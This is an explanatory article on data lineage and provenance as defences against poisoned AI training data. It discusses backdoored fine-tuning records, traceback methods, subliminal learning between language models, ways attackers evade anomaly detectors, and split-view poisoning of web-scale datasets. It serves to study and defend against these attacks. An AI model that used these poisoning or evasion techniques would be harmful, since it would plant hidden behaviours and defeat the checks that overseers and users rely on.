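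1. The company publishes the Merkle root of its 1,048,576 records, the hash of the base model, and the hash of a list of settings and data rules.
2. A sampler chooses the records for each step. With a public seed, an auditor can recompute the choice. In private mode, the company proves that each record belongs to the tree without revealing which one it is.
3. For each step, the company proves that it calculated the loss and the change to the weights according to the published rules.
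4. Each step's proof includes a hash of the weights before and after, so the company can't leave out a step unnoticed.
5. A program combines the proofs until a single short one covers the entire run.

Proving every change to a large model would be extremely slow, so the method uses LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by keeping the base weights fixed and learning a small correction. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are much smaller matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the LoRA rank is 8, A and B together contain 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W.

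The paper reports that proving each training step on a server with several graphics processors takes 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. Checking the final proof takes about 181 milliseconds on a laptop. With 64 records per step, one pass through the router company's data would take 16,384 steps, or about 76 hours of proving at rank 8 if the server handled one step at a time. Proof systems use whole numbers and approximate some functions, which raised the model's perplexity, a standard measure of error in predicting text, by 2 to 3 per cent.

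These figures need independent confirmation. The paper doesn't name the base model or give its size, and other researchers are much less optimistic. A year later, in *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote that proofs of full training take too much computation to be practical for large language models. They cite Kaizen, an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that rate, 16,384 steps would take about 171 days.

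Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove how a model learned by proving how the finished model behaves. The trainer first commits to the weights. An auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves how well the committed model predicts them. In tests with 512-token texts, proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports a shorter time for a training step with 64 texts of 2,048 tokens each, including the backward calculation that determines the weight changes. Different hardware or a very small base model might explain part of the difference, but LoRA still requires running each text through the whole model.

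A proof of how a model behaves also can't replace a proof about its training data, because a backdoored model would pass Liang and colleagues' test unless the auditor happened to include the trigger.

A dishonest trainer can get around even a sound proof of fine-tuning by poisoning the dataset before committing to it, or by starting from a base model that already contains a backdoor. The proof also begins with the committed records, so it doesn't show that the cleaning program named in the settings produced them. The trainer can also publish a proof for one model and answer customers with another. *ZKPROV* (2025) addresses this last problem by attaching a proof to each answer, linking the answer to a dataset that an outside authority, such as a healthcare institution, has authenticated. The user then relies on the authority's judgement of the data.

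For users who trust the chip's manufacturer, the trusted hardware in Atlas is a cheaper way to link data to a training run.

### Finding every model that inherited a bad source

Once someone finds a bad dataset, the company needs to know which models were trained on data from it. An impact query follows the lineage graph forward from that dataset. It finds every activity that used the dataset, adds everything those activities produced, and repeats these steps for each new item until it finds nothing new.

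Suppose a tester discovers the contractor's 300 backdoored records in June. The company fine-tuned new versions of its assistant on that dataset in March, April and May, so the query returns three models. The March version also generated 40,000 practice dialogues, which the company used to train a smaller model for its phone app. None of the 300 records appears in those dialogues, but the smaller model may have learned from the records indirectly. The query returns the smaller model only if someone recorded the March version as the source of the dialogues.

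The chain can also break between companies. If a competitor collects the assistant's answers from the public website and trains on them, neither company's graph contains the link. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* discusses tests that infer whether models belong to the same family by comparing their behaviour. These tests can make a connection plausible, but the paper describes them as weaker evidence than a signed record.

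Imprecise records can make the list too long. If the graph identifies the dataset only by name, the query also returns the January model, which the company trained before the contractor started work. If the company recorded the dataset's Merkle root for each run and kept the corresponding tree, it can check whether a particular bad record was in the version a run used.

TAIBOM uses this kind of search to link known vulnerabilities in training code to the models built with that code. The same structure links datasets to weights, so a similar query should work for poisoned data. But Safronov and colleagues leave open how to withdraw the signed statements about a dataset that turns out to be bad.

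The models on the list may also be expensive to repair. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* suggests going back to before the first affected step and repeating the training from there without the bad records. If the contractor's 300 records were scattered at random over 16,384 steps, the first would appear around step 54 on average, so the company would have to repeat more than 99 per cent of the run.

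### Tracing a bad output back to training data

An investigation can also start with a bad output, before anyone knows which records are responsible. The lineage graph alone returns the whole fine-tuning dataset, so the investigator needs traceback to find the responsible records.

Shan and colleagues developed a traceback method for classifiers, which are models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of categories. It starts from a single misclassified input and assumes that the investigator has the model and all its training data. The method repeats two operations:

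1. It estimates how each training example affected the weights in the model's last layer, and uses this to divide the examples into two groups.
2. It makes the model approximately forget one group through extra training. If the model is still at least as confident in the wrong answer, the group is innocent, and the method removes it from the search.

The second test compares two losses. Let F be the original model, F⁻ the model after forgetting the group, x the misclassified input and y the wrong answer. The group counts as innocent if

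loss(F⁻(x), y) ≤ loss(F(x), y)

Forgetting poisoned examples should make the wrong answer less likely. The method continues until it can't divide or remove any more groups, and the remaining examples are those suspected of being poisoned.

Testing groups of examples matters because a poisoning attack usually needs many examples, each with only a small effect. Influence functions, an older technique that estimates the effect of each example separately, identified poison in one image dataset with less than 69 per cent precision and recall. On the larger ImageNet dataset, the calculation hadn't finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

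Precision is the share of suspects that really are poisoned, and recall is the share of the poison that the method finds. Shan and colleagues report these results, among others:

| Attack and dataset | Training examples | Precision | Recall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet, CIFAR10 images | 50,000 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 minutes |
| BadNet, ImageNet images | 1,281,167 | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 minutes |
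| Trojan, VGGFace portraits | 2,622,000 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 minutes |
| Malware backdoor, EMBER software data | 600,000 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 minutes |

They also tested four ways an attacker might try to evade the method, and the most effective reduced precision and recall by less than 4 per cent.

Even a method with high precision can wrongly flag many images. The BadNet attacks poisoned 10 per cent of the training data by default. For ImageNet, that is about 128,000 images, and at 99.1 per cent precision the method also flags roughly 1,150 clean ones. Lineage helps because the investigator can look up who supplied each flagged image. If nearly all of them came through one contractor's account, the few from other sources were probably flagged by mistake.

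A 300-record attack on the router company would poison only 0.03 per cent of its dataset, so these results don't show whether the method would find the poisoned records. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Its tool identifies malicious participants rather than individual records. The paper also found that Shan and colleagues' method performs less well when the training data is unbalanced, even outside federated learning. Support tickets are likely to be unbalanced, with far more questions about slow connections than about firewalls.

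Language models raise further difficulties. A bad answer may contain hundreds of tokens, and the investigator has to decide which to explain. The forgetting step also involves extra training on the whole dataset, which may be practical for a million fine-tuning records but hardly for the trillions of tokens in a modern base model's training data.

The router company could start with simpler searches. If the assistant gives customers a false phone number, a text search of the training records may find it. If the model learned a behaviour from many differently worded examples, the company could ask each saved checkpoint the same question. If the bad answer first appears at the seventh checkpoint, the company could first check the records used since the sixth, although the effect of scattered poisoned records may build up too gradually for this to work. The company also needs a reliable log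 of the training order, because tests on a finished model cannot reliably show whether it trained on a particular record, as *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* points out.

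## Judging whether a recorded change was proper

Suppose the router company meets the first four conditions. It has a complete, exact and protected record of every change, and the data it checked is the data the assistant used. The record shows that labeller 17 changed 300 labels on Tuesday afternoon, but not whether she should have. The fifth condition for an all-clear is that a person or a set of rules can tell whether a change was proper. A company that makes thousands of changes a month can't have people read them all, so programs have to sort them first.

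### Rules that a program can check

A program can check whether a change was authorised if the company has written down who may change what, through which job and with whose approval. The router company's rules might look like this:

| Data | Who may change it | Through which program | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and rewritten answers | Labelling contractors | Labelling tool | A second contractor |
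| Help documents | Help-centre editors | Editing tool | Another editor, or the legal department for policies |
| Cleaned training records | Nobody by hand | Cleaning job, in its approved version | The engineer who reviewed that version |
| These rules | Security manager | Rules editor | Head of support |

For each new entry in the lineage log, the program would then do the following:

1. Verify the signature and look up the person who holds the key.
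2. Check that this person had the required role on the day of the change. An engineer who left in May may have made perfectly proper changes in April.
3. Check that the change came through the listed program.
4. Check that the right person approved it, that this person did not also make the change, and that the approval contains the hashes of the old and new contents.
5. Check that the "old" hash in this entry equals the "new" hash in the previous one. If it doesn't, something changed in between without leaving an entry.

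The hashes in the fourth step prevent the contractor from getting her colleague's approval for a harmless draft and then editing the answer again before saving it. She could do this if the approval referred only to "change request 812".

Changes made by automated jobs allow a stricter test. If the cleaning script always produces the same output from the same input, the company can rerun the approved version on Monday's ticket export and compare the output's hash with that of the cleaned records. A match shows that the script accounts for every difference between the export and the cleaned records. The test doesn't work for a job that makes unrecorded random choices or uses a language model to reword the answers.

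These rules would reject the engineer's unreviewed spelling correction and Tuesday's direct upload, which did not come through a listed program. They would accept the contractor's 300 backdoored answers if her colleague clicked "approve" without reading them, and would also accept a harmful change that two people approved in good faith.

### The 2025 joint guidance and the EU AI Act

The joint NSA guidance of May 2025 recommends keeping most of the records that such a program needs. Its advice on lineage follows a dataset from arrival to training:

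- Before taking in a dataset, the organisation should verify as far as it can that the data contains nothing malicious or inaccurate, and sign the dataset at that point.
- It should record later changes in the signed, append-only ledger.
- The original version should carry a signature, and whoever makes a later revision should sign that revision. The agencies recommend signature methods that should resist quantum computers.
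- When someone permanently alters a record, for instance by cropping an image to create extra training data, the database should store the result as a new entry with the changes documented.
- The training program should verify the database's certificate each time it opens the database, and abort the run if the check fails.

Under this advice, the contractor's 300 rewrites would leave 300 new entries, signed by her, beside the originals. These would be good evidence for an investigation, but they would pass the certificate check because she signed every entry properly. The advice on signatures covers only the person who made the change, so a company that wants separation of duties has to require the approver's signature as well. The rule about new entries also doesn't cover temporary alterations, such as rewordings that exist only while the training program runs.

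The agencies suggest requiring outside suppliers of data and models to certify that their systems are free from *known* compromised data. A supplier could truthfully certify this without ever having checked for poisoned data.

The guidance is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 10 requires data governance that covers how the provider collected the data, where it came from, and preparation steps such as labelling and cleaning. Article 15 requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. Neither article prescribes hashes, signatures or a lineage log. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to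 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The router company's assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

### Alarms on volume and distribution

Rules cannot show whether a change was proper if an authorised person made it through the right tool. To judge these changes, a company can look for unusual amounts or contents. The NSA guidance recommends using programs to search for statistically unusual records before training, and comparing the distributions of new and old data.

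A volume alarm counts changes per person per day. If a contractor usually rewrites 40 answers a day, 300 in one afternoon will stand out, but five extra a day for 60 days will not.

Whether a distribution alarm detects a change depends on how it groups records. Suppose about half of the 1,048,576 labels are 1, and someone changes 300 labels from 0 to 1. The overall share of 1s rises by 0.03 percentage points, which is less than the typical chance difference between two honestly labelled datasets of this size. But if all 300 records are among 2,000 about firewalls, the share of 1s in that category rises by 15 percentage points, about 13 times the standard error for a group of that size. The company would notice this only if it checked firewall questions separately, and an attacker could evade that check by spreading the changes over many categories.

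Other detectors learn what normal lineage looks like. *MirGuard* (Sang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes one that builds a graph from the operating system's audit log, showing which processes touched which files and network connections. A neural network converts parts of the graph into lists of numbers, and the detector groups the lists from normal activity into clusters. It then raises an alarm about any activity whose list is too far from the nearest cluster.

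An intruder can mislead this kind of detector by surrounding his program with ordinary activity, such as opening harmless files, so that the program looks less suspicious. He can also do this while the detector is still learning what is normal. MirGuard trains on deliberately altered graphs to make both attacks harder. Sang and colleagues report an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) above 96 per cent, with one measure of detection quality falling by less than 10 per cent under attack. They assume that nobody has tampered with the audit log. The method is also designed to detect intruders, and a contractor who edits answers in the labelling tool produces the same graph whether or not her edits are honest.

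### How many alarms are real

Because improper changes are rare, even an accurate check can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the company makes 10,000 changes a month, five of them improper, and its check flags 95 per cent of improper changes and only 2 per cent of proper ones. Each month, it would flag about five improper changes and about 200 proper ones.

| | Improper | Proper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
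| Changes | 5 | 9,995 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 4.75 | 199.9 | 204.65 |
| Not flagged | 0.25 | 9,795.1 | 9,795.35 |

The check raises about 205 alarms a month, of which about five are for improper changes and the rest are for harmless ones. At ten minutes each, reviewing the alarms takes 34 hours a month. The problem is worse for datasets of web images, because an image's hash can also change when a website resizes it.

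The company could make the check less sensitive, but it would then miss more of the improper changes. Restricting who may write to the data often works better. Suppose the company stops everyone except a few editors from changing records by hand, and routes the other 9,000 monthly changes through jobs that it can verify by rerunning them. Only 1,000 changes now need the statistical check. If all five improper ones are among them, the calculation becomes

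0.95 × 5 + 0.02 × 995 = 4.75 + 19.9 ≈ 25 alarms

About one alarm in five is now real, and reviewing the alarms takes four hours. The improvement comes entirely from removing proper changes that the check might have flagged, and the check itself is no better than before.

The restriction should also prevent some improper changes, since fewer people can make them. If it prevents four of the five, the check raises about 21 alarms and only about one is real. The share of real alarms falls below 5 per cent even though the company is much safer, so that share alone is a poor measure of security. The remaining improper change would come from someone with valid access, who can make it look routine, so the 95 per cent detection rate might not hold for it.

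Lineage can improve the odds further by linking alarms to the account that made the changes. Suppose 100 people make 100 changes each in a month, and one of them makes all five improper changes. Each honest person triggers about two alarms by chance. The dishonest one triggers six or seven, and on average fewer than one of the other 99 would reach seven. A reviewer who starts with the accounts that have the most alarms will probably reach the dishonest person's within the first few.

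### Reading the differences

A person ultimately has to review the flagged changes. The reviewer needs to see the old and new text side by side, along with the editor's stated reason and the ticket or policy behind it. A reviewer who sees only the new answer may find "switch off the firewall while you install the update" plausible, but the sentence looks odd beside an old answer that never mentioned the firewall.

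Reviewing a random sample as well covers changes that no alarm flagged. If the company reads one change in 20, it is almost certain to read at least one of 300 poisoned records, but has only a 23 per cent chance of reading any of five. Reviewers may also read an improper change without recognising it. If they recognise 80 per cent of the improper changes that the check flags, the company catches 76 per cent of all improper changes, or just under four of the five each month.

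The NSA guidance warns that subtle edits, such as hidden watermarks, can look valid to human reviewers and still affect what a machine learns. More careful reading may not catch such edits.

### Gradual and abrupt change

The guidance also gives a rule for telling an attack from data drift. Gradual changes in a system's accuracy and performance are more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic changes are more likely to mean that someone is trying to compromise the model, because attackers often want quick and significant effects.

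This may be right as a guess about the average attacker, although the guidance gives no figures for it. A patient attacker can make changes slowly enough to satisfy the rule. Suppose a contractor changes five of the 2,000 firewall records each working day. An alarm that compares each day with the day before and triggers at a shift of 2 percentage points would not go off, because the daily shift is only 0.25 points. After 60 working days she has changed 300 records, or 15 per cent of the category.

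Comparing each day with a fixed baseline would expose her much sooner. The total shift reaches 2 points on the eighth working day. Hashes and stored versions make this comparison possible, since the company can retrieve the March version of the dataset and list every difference.

However, the baseline has to stay fixed. If the company adopts each month's approved dataset as the new baseline, a contractor who changes one record a day shifts the category by only about 1 point before the comparison resets. She needs 15 months to change 300 records, and by then the entries for her first changes would be gone from Databricks' searchable lineage tables.

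The rule also fails in the other direction, because drift can be abrupt. The guidance itself counts a switch from miles to kilometres as drift, and that happens all at once. A merger that changes how employees access data, another cause on its list, can also be sudden. A backdoor may leave ordinary performance unchanged, in which case there is no gradual or abrupt change to notice.

Who made the changes is better evidence than how fast they were made. If customers start asking about a new router, many contractors should change their firewall answers, after a date the product team can confirm. If one account made all 40 changes, the company has a reason to read them, but this doesn't prove the changes were improper, because one contractor may handle all the firewall tickets.

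### Testing the data from each source

Origin can do more than direct a reviewer's attention. In 2017, four researchers at IBM used it to measure whether a source was harming the model. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, start from the assumption that an attacker usually controls only some of the sources, so poisoned records tend to share an origin. Their method needs a lineage record that the attacker can't forge and a small set of trusted records for testing. It works as follows:

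1. Divide the untrusted training records into groups by source, such as the sensor, account or contractor they came from.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted records, and another on all of them except one group.
3. Test both models on the trusted records.
4. If the model trained without the group is more accurate, flag the group as poisoned and remove it.
5. Repeat this for each of the other groups.

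An earlier method called RONI (Reject on Negative Impact) tests records individually. One bad record in a large dataset hardly affects accuracy, but a group of them may have a visible effect. Grouping records by contractor would also mean the router company, with 40 contractors, needs only about 40 extra training runs, rather than at least one for each of its 1,048,576 records.

The researchers simulated networks of devices that contributed data, some of them under an attacker's control. The models were support vector machines, a fairly simple kind of classifier, and had to choose between two categories, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. These are some of the results:

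| Records per device | Devices under attack | No defence | Calibrated RONI | Grouping by source | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 50.1% | 50.6% | 75.4% | 90.5% |
| 50 | 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 50 | 30% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| 70 | 30% | 51.0% | 52.2% | 72.8% | 93.0% |

Grouping by source made otherwise useless models usable. But with 50 records per device and a tenth of the devices under attack, it did worse than no defence. This is probably because the method flags a group if removing it improves accuracy by any amount, which sometimes happens by chance with a clean group. Each such mistake discards 50 good records. The method also needs enough trusted data. In another test, it helped only with at least 120 trusted records, and removed nearly all the poison with 280.

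In their follow-up paper, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues added a threshold to deal with the false alarms. They measured how much accuracy changed when they left out a group of records known to be good, and repeated this 20 times. They then flagged a source only if leaving it out improved accuracy by more than the average change plus one standard deviation. If these changes are normally distributed, about 16 per cent of honest sources will still exceed the threshold, or about six of the router company's 40 contractors. With the threshold and 300 trusted records, the method improved accuracy even when 70 per cent of the devices were under attack.

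Companies often have no trusted records to test a model on. They can set aside part of each source's data for testing, but the test set will then include an attacker's records too. The 2017 paper gives an example with 200 honest data points and 30 poisoned ones. Removing the poisoned points from the training data moved the model's decision boundary, where it switches from one category to the other, from 2.84 to −0.20, much closer to the true boundary of 0. Yet measured accuracy fell from 82 to 78 per cent, because the poisoned test records counted wrong answers as correct. Removing the same source's records from the test set as well raised accuracy from 82 to 93 per cent, which identified the source as bad. Lineage is needed to know which test records came from that source.

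Two sources working together can defeat this correction. In the follow-up paper's example, the evaluation leaves out source A's test records but keeps source B's. Removing A's poisoned training data then lowers accuracy from 89 to 78 per cent, which makes A look honest. The researchers suggest rechecking every source each time one is caught, which could require up to 1,600 comparisons for 40 contractors. In their tests without trusted data, the method no longer helped once a quarter of the data was poisoned.

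The main difficulty for the router company is that the test measures overall accuracy, which these attacks were meant to lower. The contractor's backdoor affects only messages with a certain product code, and none of the trusted test questions contains it. A model trained without her records would get the same score as one trained with them, so the method would not flag them. The follow-up paper says that users can choose a performance measure to suit the attacker's goals, but the company would have to guess those goals. An attacker could also spread his records over hundreds of accounts, so that each group has too small an effect to measure.

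### Subliminal learning

Sometimes neither the contents of the data nor an ordinary test reveals a problem, but the origin does. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, in which one language model passes a trait to another through data that appears to have nothing to do with it. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the usual experiment:

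1. Researchers give a language model, the teacher, a system prompt (a standing instruction) such as "You love owls."
2. They ask it to continue lists of numbers, and discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
3. They take a second copy of the same base model, the student, and fine-tune it on the remaining lists without the system prompt.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it often names the owl.

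Cloud and colleagues also searched the teachers' outputs for the trait. They had other language models judge the data, and tested whether a model could pick up the trait from examples in its prompt. Neither method identified the trait, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026).

One explanation is that a model contains accidental connections between unrelated things, such as owls and certain numbers. The system prompt slightly shifts which numbers the teacher chooses. A student that starts with the same weights has the same connections, so training on those numbers moves it towards owls. Hadley and Gultepe tested this by adding random noise to the weights of both models, which should create more accidental connections. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Meta's Llama. This would also explain why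 shuffling the numbers removes the effect, and why it is strongest when both models share a base.

A reviewer who read every one of these lists would approve them. Their hashes would match, and the person who generated them might have had full authority to do so. A lineage entry that recorded the generating model, its base model and its system prompt would reveal the risk. The entry needs the system prompt because the teacher in this experiment has the same weights as the ordinary base model, so an entry with only the model's name would look harmless.

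If the router company finds a backdoor in the March version of its assistant, it can discard all 40,000 practice dialogues that version generated for the phone app's model, without having to find anything wrong in any of them. This is more urgent if the two models share a base, but the trait can also pass between different base models in a variant called phantom transfer, where the teacher answers ordinary questions instead of continuing lists. Later investigation found that such answers often contain subtle traces that people and language models can spot.

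Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on LoRA and disappears with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. They also found it sensitive to the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9 per cent with no system prompt. A tester who used a different prompt could easily have missed the preference.

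Feng and colleagues dispute the main claim. In their tests, a student that learned from 25,800 number lists named the cat 3 per cent of the time after full fine-tuning, and 87 per cent of the time with the smallest LoRA correction. But other ways of restricting how far training can move a model also strengthened the effect, as did adding more lists. Full fine-tuning also passed on the trait when it used far more data. A company can't assume that a larger dataset or a gentler training method will protect it.

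It turns out that the data does identify the trait to someone with the right model. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for the system prompt s that makes the base model predict the dataset best. If s* is the prompt that the teacher had, the average prediction error is

error(s) = constant + KL(s*, s)

where KL measures how far the model's replies under s differ from its replies under s*. It is zero when the two prompts are the same, so in theory the best prompt is the teacher's own. In practice, a program first finds a numerical stand-in for the prompt, asks the model to put it into words, and keeps the wording that predicts the data best. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. The search used the same base model that had generated the data, so an investigator would want lineage to show which model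 to load.

A lineage record that shows only where each example came from can fail to reveal an improper change. In logit-linear selection, a program scores existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers by how much a system prompt increases a model's preference for the preferred answer over the rejected one. It keeps the highest-scoring pairs, and a student model trained on them can acquire the trait in the prompt. Each pair still has its original author and a matching hash, because the only improper step was choosing which pairs to keep. Hu and colleagues could recover the prompt in this case as well.

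In a November 2026 experiment, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026) used lists of truly random numbers with no teacher. Long and Paulo calculated which numbers would push the model towards or away from a chosen animal, then had the training program ignore some of them. This changed the animal that the model named as its favourite. They call the result preliminary and don't know why it works, and the most effective numbers differed between models. The dataset contained nothing improper and nobody had altered it, so the router company would have to treat the filters and skip lists in its training script as changes to the data, with an author, a reason and an approver for each.

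## Data collected from the public web

So far, the router company has had some control over its data, because the tickets, labels and help documents are on its own systems. Web pages are on other people's computers, and their owners can change them at any time without telling anyone who trains on them. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied whether and how an attacker could exploit this to get bad records into a dataset. In hundreds of earlier papers, researchers had assumed that an attacker could do so and studied what damage the records would do.

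### Datasets distributed as lists of links

Suppose the company wants its assistant to understand customers' photos of their routers, so it trains an image model on LAION-400M, a public dataset of 408 million captioned images. The non-profit LAION, which compiled the dataset, distributes the captions and the images' web addresses, but not the images. Distributing images on this scale raises problems of storage, privacy and copyright. The company therefore has to download each image from the website that hosts it, perhaps years after LAION did.

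By the time someone downloads the images on a dataset's list, a website on it may belong to someone else. People lease domain names, and when a lease runs out, anyone can register the name and decide what the server returns for every address on it. The list still has the original address and caption, but the download contains the new owner's picture. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's compiler and its users see different versions. The attacker can't change the captions, but he controls what every later download receives, so he doesn't need to know when anyone will download the data.

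This attack can work even if everything in the lineage record is true. LAION did find an image at that address with that caption. But the company trains on a different image from the one LAION processed, which breaks the fourth condition for an all-clear.

### What an attacker could buy

In May and August 2022, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no such name, and as buyable if a registrar also listed it for sale. They then ranked the buyable domains by the number of images per dollar. These are some of the results:

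| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

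At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01 per cent of each dataset for less than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,800 images. Older datasets generally have more expired domains, but even a new dataset can have some. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so some of its domains had already expired by the day of its release, when $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1 per cent of its images.

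The attack affects only people who download the images after the attacker has bought the domains. To find out whether people were still downloading them, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests for a year. Their server answered "not found" to every request for an image, so they didn't poison anything. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90 per cent of that dataset's images on the six domains and those images made up at least half of its requests there. For Conceptual Captions, 64 of 2,401 internet addresses met both conditions. Across all the datasets, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

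The researchers also tested whether the attack would work without control of the captions, using a model that learns to match pictures with text. For each of ten labels, such as "apple", they paired 1,000 captions containing the word with the same unrelated picture in their own copy of LAION-400M. The domains for all ten labels would have cost at most $1,000 in total. After training, the model gave six of the ten pictures the attacker's label. In a second test, a safety filter built on the model misclassified nine of ten harmless pictures as unsafe. Each target required changing 0.00025 per cent of the dataset. The success rates are rough because they come from 20 targets and a single training run, but they show that the attacker doesn't need to control the captions.

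Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used the attack. They searched for domains that had changed hands since each dataset's release and now returned different images. In Conceptual Captions, they found one such domain among those with more than ten images, and its new owner was a speculator who returned an advertisement for every request. In LAION-400M, about 4.2 million domains hosted at least one changed image. They examined a few thousand of these, including the 700 with the most changes, and none looked malicious. They could have missed a small attack on a domain they didn't examine.

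### Hashes and the images they discard

The compiler can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a hash of each original image with its address. The router company then hashes each image it downloads and discards any whose hash doesn't match the published one. This works as long as the compiler hashed the image before the domain changed owners.

Strict hash checks also reject images that have changed for harmless reasons. Websites often resize or crop images, save them in another format, or replace them with sharper copies. Carlini and colleagues had the original 2018 files of Conceptual Captions and downloaded the same 3.3 million addresses again in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million and left a third of the dataset.

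As far as anyone knows, none of those 1.8 million mismatches was an attack. Looking at each image for ten seconds would take 5,000 hours, so a company that applies the check will discard the mismatched images and accept a less capable model.

A company could lose fewer images by checking the domain's registration date as well as the image's hash, as the researchers did in their search. It would discard a changed image only if the domain had also been re-registered since the compiler visited it. In Conceptual Captions, this combination flagged only three of the domains with more than ten images: the speculator's, and two whose owners had let the registration lapse and then renewed it. Unlike the hash alone, the combined check would miss changes made by an attacker who broke into a website without buying its domain, or by an owner who replaced his own pictures.

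Reviewers for a 2024 security conference accepted the paper but objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, so it reveals no fundamental flaw in any defence. The authors replied that the protection was missing from every large dataset of the past decade. To explain why, they said that when they told LAION-400M's developers about the attack, the developers made hashes available but optional, because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. The reviewers are right that the cryptography isn't new. But the problem is more than an oversight, because users can't be expected to routinely switch on a defence that discards two thirds of the data.

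### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash summarises what an image looks like, such as its broad pattern of light and dark, so a resized copy gets the same hash or a very similar one. It seems the company could use these hashes to keep many of the 1.8 million images that a strict check would discard.

A perceptual hash can tolerate harmless changes only because many different files share the same value. An attacker can exploit this by computing the original picture's hash, then adjusting the pixels of a different picture until its hash matches. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) reports efficient attacks of this kind on PhotoDNA and PDQ, which online platforms use to recognise known images of child abuse. It also reports attacks that alter a known image slightly so that it no longer matches.

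Carlini and colleagues count COYO-700M as unprotected even though it came with perceptual hashes. Such hashes could help the company sort its mismatches, since an image that fails even a perceptual check has probably changed a great deal. But they can't show that an image is safe, because a careful attacker's image would pass the check.

### Publishing hashes and checking them

PubFig and FaceScrub, two collections of celebrity faces, had cryptographic hashes before the study, but neither project provided an official download program. The researchers examined the six most popular unofficial scripts for each dataset. Only one script per dataset checked the hashes, and for PubFig the user had to run a separate script to check them.

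After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets added hashes of the image contents: two versions of Conceptual Captions, LAION-400M, and the three parts of LAION-5B. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared, including Falcon RefinedWeb, had no hashes. By contrast, *DataComp* (2023), which introduced CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion links released in April 2023, lists a SHA-256 hash for each image as a safeguard against poisoning.

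Whether users check these hashes depends largely on one program, img2dataset, which made about three quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains. The researchers added an option to it that verifies hashes during the download. This option is still off by default, according to the program's current documentation (*img2dataset*, PyPI), which suggests it to anyone who wants to be "extra safe" and warns that some of the discarded images are still good. DataComp's instructions for downloading CommonPool tell users to run a script based on img2dataset and don't mention hash checks, so a user would have to read the code to learn whether the script makes them. This matters to many people, since *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets.

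By default, img2dataset computes a SHA-256 hash of each image it downloads and stores the hash with the caption. The router company can use these hashes to check its own copy for later changes. To find images that an attacker swapped on the web before the download, the company has to compare its hashes with the dataset compiler's.

This comparison works only if both hashes were made with the same algorithm. Carlini and colleagues say the LAION datasets come with SHA-256 hashes, but LAION (2024) describes those for LAION-5B as MD5 and SHA-1. The company may not be able to hash the original files again, because img2dataset resizes images by default and the originals may be gone. MD5 also allows someone to make two different pictures with the same hash, but a site owner would have to prepare both before the dataset's compiler visited, so a person who later buys the expired domain couldn't exploit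 this.

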